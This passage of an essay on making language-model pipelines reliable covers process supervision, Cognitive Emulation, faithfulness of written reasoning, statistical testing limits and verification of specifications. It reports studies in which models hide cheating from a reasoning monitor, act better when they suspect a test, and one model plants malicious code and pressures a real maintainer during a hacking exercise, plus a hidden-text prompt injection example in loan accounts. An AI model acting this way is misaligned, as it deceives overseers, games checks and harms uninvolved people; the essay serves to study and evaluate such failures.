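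With one layer of copies, about 25 hours of thinking go into the answer. With two layers, it takes about 2,500 hours, more than a working year, and with three, more than a hundred working years. Yet nobody in the hierarchy works for more than 15 minutes, so a supervisor could check any single piece. Ought wanted to support a plan by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in which a model learns to imitate people on the small tasks and then replaces the copies. This works only for questions that can be divided into 15-minute pieces, and some may not be.

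### Supervising the process

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, distinguishes two ways of supervising a machine-learning system. Developers can supervise outcomes, adjusting the whole system until its final results score well, or supervise the process, judging each step by whether it is the right thing to do. The essay's example is someone wondering whether to take iron supplements. A sensible process is to make the question precise, search for studies, discard those that cover the wrong people or carry a high risk of bias, and summarize the rest. You can criticize any of these steps without knowing whether iron would have helped.

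Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons for preferring this approach. First, for questions such as the effect of a policy over 30 years, outcomes arrive too late to learn from. Second, even when outcomes are available, developers can only measure a stand-in for what they want. It may be easier for a capable enough system to make the measurement look good, for instance by tampering with the sensors, than to do the job. People may avoid this problem if they understand the role of each component and have built it on an argument that it will fill that role. The essay calls building systems this way "safety by construction".

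The phrase and the reasoning are both close to Dijkstra's, since in each case people trust a system because of its structure and not its past results. But the arguments differ in kind, because each step of the square root derivation had an obligation that was either true or false. An instruction such as "Discard studies with a high risk of bias" has no such obligation, and two careful reviewers may apply it differently.

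Separate components also don't help if the developers train all of them together on the final result. Stuhlmüller and Byun's example is MuZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess at expert level. One of its networks looks like a model of how the game unfolds, but training only made the networks useful in combination, so this one need not represent anything a person would recognize. The same could happen to the loan pipeline if the bank trained step 1 only on whether the final answer was right. The model could learn to return (4, 1) for every company that meets the condition and (2, 1) for every company that doesn't. Every final answer would then be correct, but the numbers would not be the company's actual profit and interest.

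Experiments on school mathematics supported part of Ought's case. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that training on final answers alone produced about as many correct answers as training on steps, with less labeling work. Correct reasoning, however, required feedback on the steps or a learned substitute for it. With such feedback, 3.4% of correct answers rested on faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% in the best earlier results. A year later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgments of single steps in solutions to harder problems. They trained one model on these judgments and another on final answers, then had each choose the best of many attempted solutions. The model trained on steps chose a correct solution for 78% of the problems, and the model trained on final answers did so for 72%. Mathematics suits this method, though, because people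 can usually agree on whether a line follows from the one before.

### Cognitive Emulation

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposes that developers build only systems that are good at a task, such as chess, for the same reasons people are. It uses "Magic" to mean any computation that works without anyone knowing how. Developers should use as little Magic as possible and keep track of where it is, much as the programming language Rust makes programmers mark code that may access memory unsafely. A system built this way should stay within roughly human abilities and fail in roughly human ways. The proposed test is whether such systems could replace the people in an organization without much change in how it behaves.

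Conjecture left most technical details out of the proposal because its competitors were racing to build more powerful AI. Its *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), published five months later, is more concrete about what to avoid: ever larger models, autonomous agents, big black boxes, and systems trained end to end without supervision. Conjecture wants developers to build libraries of small modules from ordinary software and specialized models, with a person in the loop. It promises that this approach will provide "guarantees about what the system will do, why it will do it".

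One reader commented under Conjecture's proposal that people don't know how to build safe systems out of humans either, citing the AI companies themselves as an example. The reader added that making a machine safe for the same reasons as a human requires knowing those reasons. Connor Leahy, Conjecture's founder, said in a 2023 interview that he expected one could remove such a system's human limits and make it superhuman just by changing some variables, and that its safety argument would then fail.

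In late 2024, Conjecture published a roadmap for what it called cognitive software. Its rule was to use as much code as possible, put limits on the neural parts, and not build a system whose behavior you can't ensure. The company had begun work on a programming language for model calls, inspired by Rocq's proof-scripting language. In that language, a single keyword tries a step and restores the earlier state if the step fails. With the same feature for model calls, a programmer could discard a bad reply and undo everything it had changed.

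The roadmap's main example of growth without a bigger model was Voyager, a 2023 system in which GPT-4 played Minecraft by writing short programs. Later programs could call earlier ones, so the system gained abilities in a form that people can read. Voyager also shows how quickly such a library becomes untidy. Its early programs did sensible things like crafting a chest or mining coal, but it later added a program for catching exactly five fish and a second version of its program for mining five pieces of coal. A collection of thousands of such programs might not be readable, even though each program is.

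### What a bound on a model call can be

"Bounded" could mean several things for a single call, and software can enforce only some of them.

| Limit | Can software enforce it? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Context: the model sees only certain text | Yes, because a program assembles the prompt | The model still has everything it learned in training |
| Tools: the model can cause only certain actions | Yes, because a program carries out the actions | The model can misuse a permitted action |
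| Output type: the reply has a certain form | Yes, with a grammar or a check on the reply | A reply in the right form can be false |
| Task: the model does this job and no other | No, the prompt can only ask for it | The model may do something else that fits the form |

Training a model for a single task makes other behavior rarer without ruling it out. According to a footnote in Conjecture's own proposal, this limit is hard to establish because people discovered many of GPT-3's abilities long after its release. The roadmap's most speculative idea for helping with this was to train an "empty" model on patterns of thought without facts, then add facts one at a time and check what the model had learned from each. Conjecture said it couldn't afford to build one.

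The enforceable limits are real guarantees, and the law of composition applies to them without any statistics. Let $C$ be the model call together with the code around it, $y$ its output, $T$ the set of permitted outputs, and $W$ everything else in the bank's systems. Software can ensure

$$\{P\}\; C\; \{\,y \in T \text{ and } W \text{ is unchanged}\,\}$$

on every run, if the trusted base is sound. If no component of a pipeline can change the loan register, then the pipeline can't change it either. What the bank wants to know, however, is

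$$\{P\}\; C\; \{\,y \text{ is the right answer}\,\},$$

and none of the limits in the table implies that.

Suppose a borrower hides white text in its accounts that reads "operating profit 20 million" and tells the model to use this figure. If the model has no tools, the hidden text can't make it send an email or approve a loan. But it can make the model return 20 million with a word-for-word quotation, which the proved program from the last section would find in the document. With these limits on the model, the worst result is that the system wrongly returns "met".

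To bound the harm a model's answer can do, a designer has to limit both what the model can put into the answer and what later code does with it. An answer that must be "met", "not met" or "undecided" carries at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, bits of information, so the model can hardly use it to pass on a hidden plan. A free-text summary can carry thousands of bits. But if "met" automatically releases a payment of 50 million, a single wrong answer can still send out the money.

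### Whether a readable step shows what the model computed

Conjecture also promised to tell users *why* a system acts as it does. That requires the system's written reasoning to reflect the computation that produced the answer. Researchers call this property faithfulness, and several experiments in 2023 tested whether language models' written reasoning has it.

Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models chose (A) more often and became less accurate. Their written reasoning justified the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern. Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it, then checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the model was probably not relying on the text. How much models relied on their written reasoning varied greatly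 between tasks, and on most tasks larger, more capable models relied on it less.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, also at Anthropic, directly tests Ought's idea. A model split each question into subquestions, separate calls answered these without seeing the original question, and a last call combined the answers. Compared with reasoning in one piece, the final answer changed far more often when the researchers tampered with the reasoning, and misleading examples had less influence. Accuracy was somewhat lower, though still better than when the model answered without reasoning first.

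Running the steps as separate calls explains much of this. A model that reasons and answers in one call can look back at the whole question while it writes the answer, so its written reasoning may not affect the answer. A separate call has only the text it receives. In the loan pipeline, the last two steps receive only two numbers, so an employee who reads those numbers knows everything about the company that these steps used. But the employee doesn't know why the model picked those numbers. The model that chooses the subquestions has also seen the whole question, and it can influence the result by leaving some out.

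Models that reason at length before answering also often leave out of their reasoning what influenced their answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints to the answer into questions. In cases where the model evidently used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Visible reasoning is still useful for catching misconduct. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in the same year that a monitor caught a model cheating on programming tasks much more often when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. But when they trained the model to avoid reasoning that the monitor flagged, it learned to keep cheating without writing down its intention.

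That result is a problem for process supervision. A reward for steps that look right is itself an outcome measure, and a model can learn to game it, as Stuhlmüller and Byun feared for final results. Inspecting the steps is safer than training the model on how they look.

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found that models have trouble hiding their reasoning when a task is so hard that they need to write it out. On such tasks, the models evaded a monitor only with substantial help, such as detailed instructions from people. But decomposition produces small steps, which are usually easy enough for a model to do without writing anything down. The text passed between these steps is therefore good evidence of what each step was given, but not of how it reached its answer.

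### Whether builders will keep systems readable

Stuhlmüller and Byun admitted that developers can almost always improve a score by training the whole system end to end, and that doing so soon destroys the separate meaning of the parts. They hoped that a system made of readable steps might protect itself by having one component reject any change that would blur another's role. But whoever runs the system has to want such a component and keep it even when a competitor's score is higher. Conjecture makes a similar concession in a footnote to its proposal, which compares the chess program AlphaZero with the older Deep Blue. AlphaZero taught itself and was much stronger than Deep Blue, which needed a great deal of specialized human work.

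Modularity also has commercial advantages, because a company can reuse a tested component in many products. Developers sometimes accept lower accuracy for readability. When an early version of DeepSeek-R1 mixed languages in its reasoning, its developers rewarded it for keeping to one, which made it slightly less accurate. They also tried rewarding individual steps, but gave up because it was hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether one was correct. They ended up relying mainly on rewards for final answers.

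Ought's work went into a commercial research assistant, Elicit. Ought (2023) announced that it had spun Elicit off as a separate company, which had raised \$9 million and taken on most of Ought's staff. Ought expected to do very little for the next few years. Elicit began with fixed procedures for reviewing scientific literature. Elicit (2025) then introduced an agent that turns a user's request into a "systematic program" and runs it. Ought had foreseen this in 2022, when it described choosing the decomposition as another subtask that a system could do itself. Because the agent writes the program after the user makes a request, nobody has examined the procedure beforehand.

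A newer version of Elicit's agent offers "process verification" and a citation for every sentence. Elicit also built a benchmark that grades the reasoning behind decisions in drug development. Elicit reports that the agent covered 76.7% of the key considerations, compared with 68.8% for Claude Opus 5 Max. The benchmark is loosely a form of process supervision, since it scores the reasons for a decision and not the drug's later success. However, Elicit was testing its own product, and an answer can mention every important consideration and still weigh them badly.

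A critic of Conjecture's roadmap wrote that developers often lose legibility when they increase capability, and that this would plausibly happen here too. Leahy replied that anyone who gives up legibility is no longer following the method, which he conceded was trivially true. He considered the choice to build illegible systems political, and therefore a problem for governance rather than engineering. The critic thought governance was a bad thing to rely on here, because the incentive to choose capability is huge and the boundary between legible and illegible systems is fuzzy.

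According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, Leahy led Conjecture until 2026 and is US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. Conjecture had meanwhile turned the first stage of its roadmap into a platform for building software around model calls, and advertised for partners on its product page, *Tactics*.

The critic's point about the boundary is hard to answer. Elicit's agent shows its sources and lets users follow its reasoning as it works, but a model writes the plan, and the reasoning users see may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Legislators who required legible AI would have to decide whether such a system qualifies. A regulator could much more easily check compliance with a rule about enforceable limits, such as which tools a model may use and which of its outputs may take effect without a person's approval.

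## The view that only tests of the whole system count

The readable systems that Ought and Conjecture wanted still contain model calls whose inner workings nobody can follow. One response is to stop reasoning about the steps and judge the whole pipeline only by how often it gives a wrong answer on the work it will actually do. Much of the AI industry already works this way, releasing a model or an agent once it scores well on a large set of tasks.

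### Nothing to refine

To decide whether one thing refines another, we need rules that settle what each of them does. A programming language has such rules, called its semantics, and they derive the meaning of a program from the meanings of its parts. A programmer can therefore replace one fragment of the square root program and leave the rest alone.

A prompt has no rules of this kind. Nobody can calculate what the words "use the figures for the whole group" contribute to a model's reply, and an unrelated sentence elsewhere in the prompt may change their effect. A model does have a semantics in a trivial sense, because its weights determine the probability of every possible reply, but that definition consists of billions of multiplications, none of which refers to profit or interest. Dijkstra wanted people to use a system's internal structure rather than rely on tests. Where they can't,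 his argument supports testing, because runs of the system are the only evidence they have.

*Can chatbots craft correct code?*, a December 2025 essay from the security company Trail of Bits, makes part of this argument. It responds to developers who compare the move to language models with the earlier one from assembly code to C. A C compiler changes a program's form but preserves its meaning, and if the meaning changes, the compiler has a bug. A language model comes with no such guarantee. If asked to "add error handling", it may catch exceptions on one run and add logging on the next, and both are reasonable readings of the request.

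The essay's small example is a C function that adds 1 to an integer. Three leading models all translated it into Python as `return n + 1`. In C, adding 1 to the largest integer is undefined, so the program may do anything, whereas Python returns a larger number. Trail of Bits counts this as a change of meaning that the models missed. By the definition of refinement, though, the Python function is a valid refinement of the C function, because it gives the same result wherever C defines one, and any result is acceptable where C does not. The translation is wrong only if the original programmer relied on what one particular compiler did at the limit. The essay raises that possibility too, but proving a translator correct would not have revealed that reliance either.

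The other example is harder to dismiss. Vendetect, a tool that finds code copied from one repository to another, crashed for a user, who asked Claude to fix it. Claude rewrote a central recursive function. This stopped the crash, but the new function didn't work, so the tool produced no output. The crash had actually come from two files whose names differed only in capitalization, which the user's Mac treated as the same. A test that checked only for crashes would have passed, but the tool's unit tests failed. Trail of Bits concludes that passing tests is not enough and that developers need formal verification of what models write. The essay therefore supports the claim about semantics but rejects the conclusion that testers draw from it.

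A specification concerns inputs and outputs, so step 1 of the loan pipeline has a postcondition whatever happens inside the model. Nobody can derive that step from its specification, but the bank can measure how often it goes wrong and use that error rate in the union bound. A tester who wants to ignore the parts therefore needs further reasons, one of which is that the parts may soon be unnecessary.

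### Models that do the whole task

Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argued that AI methods built on human insight into a problem have repeatedly lost to general methods with more computing power. A hand-made decomposition is built on that kind of insight. A team may spend a year dividing a task into steps, and the next model may then do the whole task in one go.

The usual measure of this progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in hours of expert human work, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. In March 2025 the best model's horizon was about an hour, and such models succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks longer than about four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached about five hours, and *I underestimated AI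 capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that its successor, released ten weeks afterwards, reached about twelve. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, with a doubling about every 3.6 months. Models have also improved at pure execution. GPT-6 Astra completed most of its 16-problem chains in a single call, and these are the kind of long dependent calculation that 2025 models went wrong on.

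A 50% success rate is too low for a bank. If failures came at a constant rate per hour of work, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would succeed 95% of the time only on tasks of about two hours. Someone who favors undivided models can reply that longer horizons will come with time. Raising the 95% horizon to 27 hours requires a 13.5-fold increase, which would take a little over 13 months at the present pace. By the same calculation, reaching a failure rate of one in a million on 27-hour tasks would take almost six years, if the trend lasts that long and the failure rate really is constant.

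The trend is more certain than the individual numbers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Cotra gives a wide 95% interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, for the model with the twelve-hour horizon because few of METR's tasks were long enough to challenge it. Equal multiples also don't mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates from 228 tasks that a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

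Models do much worse on real work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the company's models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

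*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares the horizons estimated from models' general benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google observed in their own work. At 80% success, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios probably overstate the gap, because the benchmark horizons are extrapolated rather than measured by METR, and because no model can reach 80% at any length if a fifth of the requests inside a company are impossible for anyone. Even so, a factor of 33 would be hard to explain away. The gap weakens the case for undivided models, but it also supports the testers' main principle, because only a test on the actual work revealed it.

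### What a clean record establishes

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each run, independently. The chance that it gets through $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 is $-\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$, rounded up. If the true rate were higher than the bound, a record this good would occur less than one time in twenty.

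| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 0.5% | about 600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |
| 5 in 100 million | about 60 million |

One failure raises the bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, and three failures raise it to about $7.8/n$. If the developers change the system in response to a failure, they have a new system, and strictly the count starts again at zero. The same happens when a company replaces the model behind a service, which some companies do every few months.

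For the formula to apply, the test cases must also be a random sample of the cases the system will meet in use, and somebody must be able to recognize a wrong answer. Three million runs in which nobody noticed a mistake prove very little if the mistakes look like ordinary answers.

### Butler and Finelli's limit

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA applied this arithmetic to flight control and similar systems in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Engineers required these systems to have a failure probability of around one in a billion on a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails once in about ten billion hours. One copy on a test bench would take 1.1 million years, on average, to show its first failure, and 10,000 copies tested together would take 114 years.

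They then examined two ways around the problem. One is to measure how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, and extrapolate. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but testers would have to wait about 340,000 years for the twenty-third bug to appear.

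The other is to have separate teams write three versions and take a vote. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. This is von Neumann's calculation again, and it assumes independence, which nobody can confirm by observation at such low failure rates. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million. Testers could run the system for 100 years and most likely never see a joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would estimate a joint failure rate hundreds of times lower than the real one. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can refute independence for such systems but can never establish it.

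Safety engineers largely accepted the point. Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 still recommends statistical testing, despite stating that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

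Butler and Finelli allowed an exception, however, for systems that receive inputs infrequently, and it fits many language-model pipelines. A flight controller handles ten inputs a second, but if a system handles only one a month and testers can run each in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could show that it meets the same one-in-a-billion requirement. They left such systems out of their study because engineers don't usually class them as real-time systems. They also warned that their estimated test times could be too short, since slower systems usually take longer to process each input and testers need time to judge each answer.

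Suppose the bank using the loan pipeline examines 1,000 companies a year and will accept one wrong answer in ten years, a rate of 1 in 10,000. To show by testing that the pipeline meets this rate, the bank needs it to answer about 30,000 test cases without an error. The tests run quickly because the calls can go in parallel, but employees first have to find the right answers. At 15 minutes per company, that takes 7,500 hours, more than four years' work for one person. The present pipeline, with its 2% error rate, would get about 600 of the cases wrong.

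### The price of testing the parts

The second argument made by people who test whole systems is that testing each kind of step separately takes too many trials. Suppose a task has a million steps and may fail at most 5% of the time. The union bound allows each step an error rate of 5 in 100 million. Demonstrating that rate takes about 60 million trials without an error for each kind of step, or about 600 million for a pipeline with ten kinds.

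Testing the whole task to the same standard takes 59 clean runs. Each run contains a million steps, so the system executes 59 million of them, almost exactly as many as for one kind of step tested alone. In general, for $s$ steps and a permitted failure rate $\delta$,

$$\underbrace{\frac{3}{\delta}\times s}_{\text{steps in tests of the whole}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{3}{\delta/s}}_{\text{trials of one kind of step}}.$$

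But someone testing the whole system has to judge only 59 final answers and does not need a separate sample for every kind of step. Testing the whole system also finds mistakes in how the parts fit together, such as the error in the first section's rounding example, which component tests would never have caught.

As a test of the whole system, MAKER's million perfect moves were a single clean run. By the formula, that gives 95% confidence only that the failure rate is at most 95%. Nearly all the confidence that a second run would succeed must therefore come from reasoning about the parts.

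Testing parts separately has advantages that this comparison leaves out. If forty loan conditions use the same two figures, one large test of the reading step covers all forty. If the bank changes the limit in step 3, it doesn't have to retest step 1. A step proved correct needs no trials. In the loan pipeline, that leaves only one step to measure, so testing that step takes as many trials as testing the whole pipeline.

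### Conformal prediction

A clean record produces one number for the system. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, attaches a statistical guarantee to the outputs instead, by allowing the system to give several candidate answers when it is unsure. For the bank's reading step it would work like this:

1. Collect $n$ past accounts for which employees have established the operating profit. These are the calibration cases.
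2. Have the model assign a confidence to every candidate figure in each document. The score of a figure is 1 minus its confidence, so a high score means that the model thought it unlikely.
3. List the scores of the *right* figures from lowest to highest, and take the one in place $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate the bank will tolerate. Call it $q$.
4. For a new company, return every figure whose score is at most $q$.

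With 99 accounts and $\alpha = 10\%$, $k$ is 90. If the ninetieth score is 0.7, the system returns every figure to which the model assigns at least 0.3 confidence. It may return one figure, or both this year's profit and last year's.

The returned set contains the right figure with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The proof assumes that the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, so that any order of the $n+1$ cases was equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to land in any of the $n+1$ places, so it lands among the first $k$ with probability at least $k/(n+1)$, here 90 in 100. The proof assumes nothing about the model, so the guarantee holds even for a bad model, though a bad model has to return long lists to meet it.

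The 90% is an average over companies and over the possible draws of calibration cases. If one company in ten presents its accounts in an unusual way and the model misreads all of them, the guarantee still holds. The guarantee also does not apply separately to the cases where the system returns a single figure, which are the ones the bank would like to process automatically. If half the companies get a single figure and all the errors fall among them, 20% of the automatic answers are wrong. Like ordinary testing, the method needs many cases to guarantee a low error rate. For a finite cutoff, $n$ must be at least $1/\alpha - 1$, so a guarantee of at most one error in a million takes at least 999,999 calibration cases.

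Rubin-Toles and colleagues applied the method to reasoning in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025). Earlier work had split a model's answer into claims and removed the doubtful ones. This works for a biography, but in a proof it can leave a true claim without the claims that support it. Their method graphs which claims depend on which, and keeps a claim only if it also keeps the claims it depends on. It uses calibration cases to set how confident the system must be to keep them. On mathematics problems, 90% of the filtered answers contained only correct and properly supported claims, and the filter kept at least 80% of the original claims.

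A guarantee that each answer has at most a 10% chance of error is good for a filter but weak for a pipeline, because the union bound allows up to a 100% chance that at least one of ten answers in a row is wrong. The guarantee also covers only what remains after filtering, so an answer that is empty or has lost its conclusion can still satisfy it.

### When new cases differ from the tests

Both the $3/n$ bound and conformal prediction assume that new cases resemble the old ones, but the documents a bank processes can change. For financial years starting in 2027, the accounting standard IFRS 18 requires companies to show operating profit as a defined subtotal, which changes the layout of many accounts. The model may be more or less accurate on the new layout, but the old test results no longer bound its error rate. The model may also have been trained on the published accounts of well-known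 companies and have memorized their profits, in which case it will do better on the bank's historical test cases than on next year's documents.

Borrowers also choose what they send. A test on randomly drawn accounts may show that only one layout in a million makes the model give a wrong answer, but a borrower in difficulty who discovers that layout will use it every time. The risk from such a borrower depends on how much effort it takes to find a failure, not on the average failure rate.

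With recent models, the resemblance can break down in a third way, because the model may notice that it is being tested. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw a related problem, in which a model treated real people as part of a test. During a test of hacking skills, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The model had described the real people as simulated "personas" belonging to the exercise. AISI (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

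In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation with simulated tools. On long tasks a model works from a summary of what it has done so far, and the researchers added evidence to that summary that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person. When asked directly after about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. When it simply continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. A section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would hurt real people.

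This is the best evidence for the view that only tests of the whole system count. The model would have done well on a separate test of whether it could tell permitted targets from forbidden ones, and only a run of the whole task showed what it would do.

The same investigation shows how such runs can mislead. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it recognized the simulation too often for the results to mean much. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but they think it may have improved on earlier models partly because it suspected that its conduct was being tested. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence of a fault even when the model has said it is in a simulation. Good behavior is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test. If a model recognizes nine tests in ten, only 300 of 3,000 clean runs show how it acts when it suspects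 nothing, and the bound for those situations rises from 0.1% to 1%. The tester can't be sure which 300 they are, since the model may not mention its suspicion in its written reasoning.

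## Whether the parts can be given specifications

Even judging a pipeline only by its results requires a specification of the final answer, because a tester who counts wrong answers has to know which answers are wrong. Reasoning about the parts also requires a specification for every component.

### From arithmetic to judgment

Components differ greatly in how much of their job anyone can write down. These are steps that a bank's lending pipeline might contain:

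| Step | What a program can check | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Divide profit by interest | The whole result | Nothing |
| Write a function that sorts a list | That the output is in order and has the same items, for every list | Nothing |
| Read operating profit from the accounts | That the number occurs in a quoted passage | Whether it is the profit the loan agreement means |
| Pick the passages that bear on a borrower's risk | That the passages occur in the document | Whether they matter, and whether anything important is missing |
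| Decide whether a borrower's recovery plan is convincing | That the answer is "yes" or "no" | Nearly everything |

Keles compares software to a car. A database is like the engine, with a simple interface and a mathematical account of what it should do. A user interface is like the seat, for which there are guidelines and tastes but no formula. Keles therefore wants people to name the properties they verified instead of talking about "verified software".

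The steps in the middle of the table can still have a usable specification. Measuring an error rate only requires competent people to agree on which outputs are wrong. But their disagreements limit how low an error rate anyone can claim. Suppose two employees disagree about the operating profit in 3% of accounts. If the model's error rate is 0.4% by one employee's answers, it is at least 2.6% by the other's. More test cases won't close that gap. The bank has to write a better definition of operating profit, for example one that covers exceptional items.

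When no program can check a judgment, Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, proposes writing a specification for a record of the judgment. For example, an AI agent decides whether a set of tests is enough to show that a program meets a requirement, then writes an evidence file listing the inputs it relied on and its reasons. Ordinary code checks that the file exists and that the inputs are accurate. If an input changes later, the check fails and the agent has to reconsider. The code does not check the reasons, although other agents can review them for oversights. The bank could do this with the borrower's recovery plan, but it would have an exact postcondition only for the record of the judgment.

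### Verified programs with nothing to verify

Code is at the easy end of the table, yet a proof about code can still miss its purpose. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, split the word "verified" into three questions:

- Did the verifier accept the program?
- Does the proved postcondition refer to the specification written for the task?
- Does that specification capture what the user wanted?

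If a program meant to return the largest number in a list has no postcondition, the verifier checks properties such as termination and accepts it, because there is no claim about the result to prove. The program may instead come with a proof that its result satisfies a condition named `MaxCorrect`, but that condition may allow any number from zero up. The program can then return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and still be "verified".

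To see how often this happens, Vempaty and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for 1,447 short programming tasks, with ten attempts at each, following a method that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula published in 2025. A script collected the postconditions of every program that Dafny accepted and searched them for the name of any condition or function defined in the separate specification file. The percentages below are shares of the accepted programs.

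| Task set | Accepted by Dafny | Any postcondition | Postcondition that uses the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,625 of 1,640 | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,217 of 2,280 | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 9,731 of 10,550 | 10.6% | 2.3% |

A developer could truthfully report that 99.1% of the HumanEval programs passed verification, even though about 95% of those had no postcondition. The likely cause is the worked example in the prompt, which also lacked one. It listed expected results for a few inputs, but Dafny assumes these results are correct rather than proving them. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting a single verification figure, not the method itself.

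The script is a crude test. It rejects a good postcondition written out in full without a name from the specification file, and it accepts a named condition that is always true. The 1.9% is therefore not the share of meaningful proofs. The 5.3% is more informative, because a program without a postcondition has no stated result to prove. Of all attempts, 92.6% passed HumanEval's ordinary tests and 77.4% passed a harder set, but at least 355 of the 1,625 accepted programs, more than a fifth, must have failed the harder tests.

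Answering the last of the three questions requires a system that always refers to its specification. Vempaty and colleagues used their own system, VCG, in which one model call writes the specification, others write the program and the proof, and the script rejects any component whose postcondition ignores the specification. On two sets of Rust tasks, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed hidden tests. In the first section's terms, these are accepted-error rates for a checker that made no mistake in its proofs. The obvious explanation is that the specifications allowed wrong results, but the researchers did not rule out faults in the translation to Rust or in the tests.

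They then examined the 1,316 programs in the second set that had passed the tests. They turned each postcondition into a small program and tested whether it could tell right outputs from wrong ones. They also compared the preconditions with reference ones. Only 535 (41%) passed every check, so a program can evidently be right while its specification is wrong. Its users may not care, but the next component in a pipeline can assume only what the specification states.

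### Contracts written by models

Richter and Wehrheim (2025), in *Beyond Postconditions*, looked more closely at how models get specifications wrong. They gave three models the English descriptions of 164 HumanEval tasks and asked for formal contracts. Let $f$ be the correct program. They call a contract sound if, for every input $x$,

$$\text{Pre}(x) \Rightarrow x \text{ is a valid input} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Pre}(x) \Rightarrow \text{Post}(x, f(x)).$$

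A sound contract never raises an alarm about the correct program. A contract is complete if every faulty program violates it on some input.

One task is to find the largest prime factor of $n$, and its description lets the programmer assume that $n$ is greater than 1 and not prime. A model wrote the postcondition that the result divides $n$ and has no smaller divisor except 1. This specification is unsound because it has no precondition, so a verifier reports a bug in the correct program at $n = 1$. It is also incomplete because it accepts 2 for $n = 12$, although the largest prime factor is 3.

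Richter and Wehrheim compared an existing prompt that asks only for a postcondition with their own, which asks for the whole contract. The comparison covered GPT-5, GPT-4o and the open model CodeQwen 2.5, with one attempt per task.

| The prompt asks for | Contract agrees with the tests | Contract is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Postcondition only | 59.1–86.6% | 11.5–13.4% |
| Precondition and postcondition | 73.6–89.0% | 66.7–81.1% |

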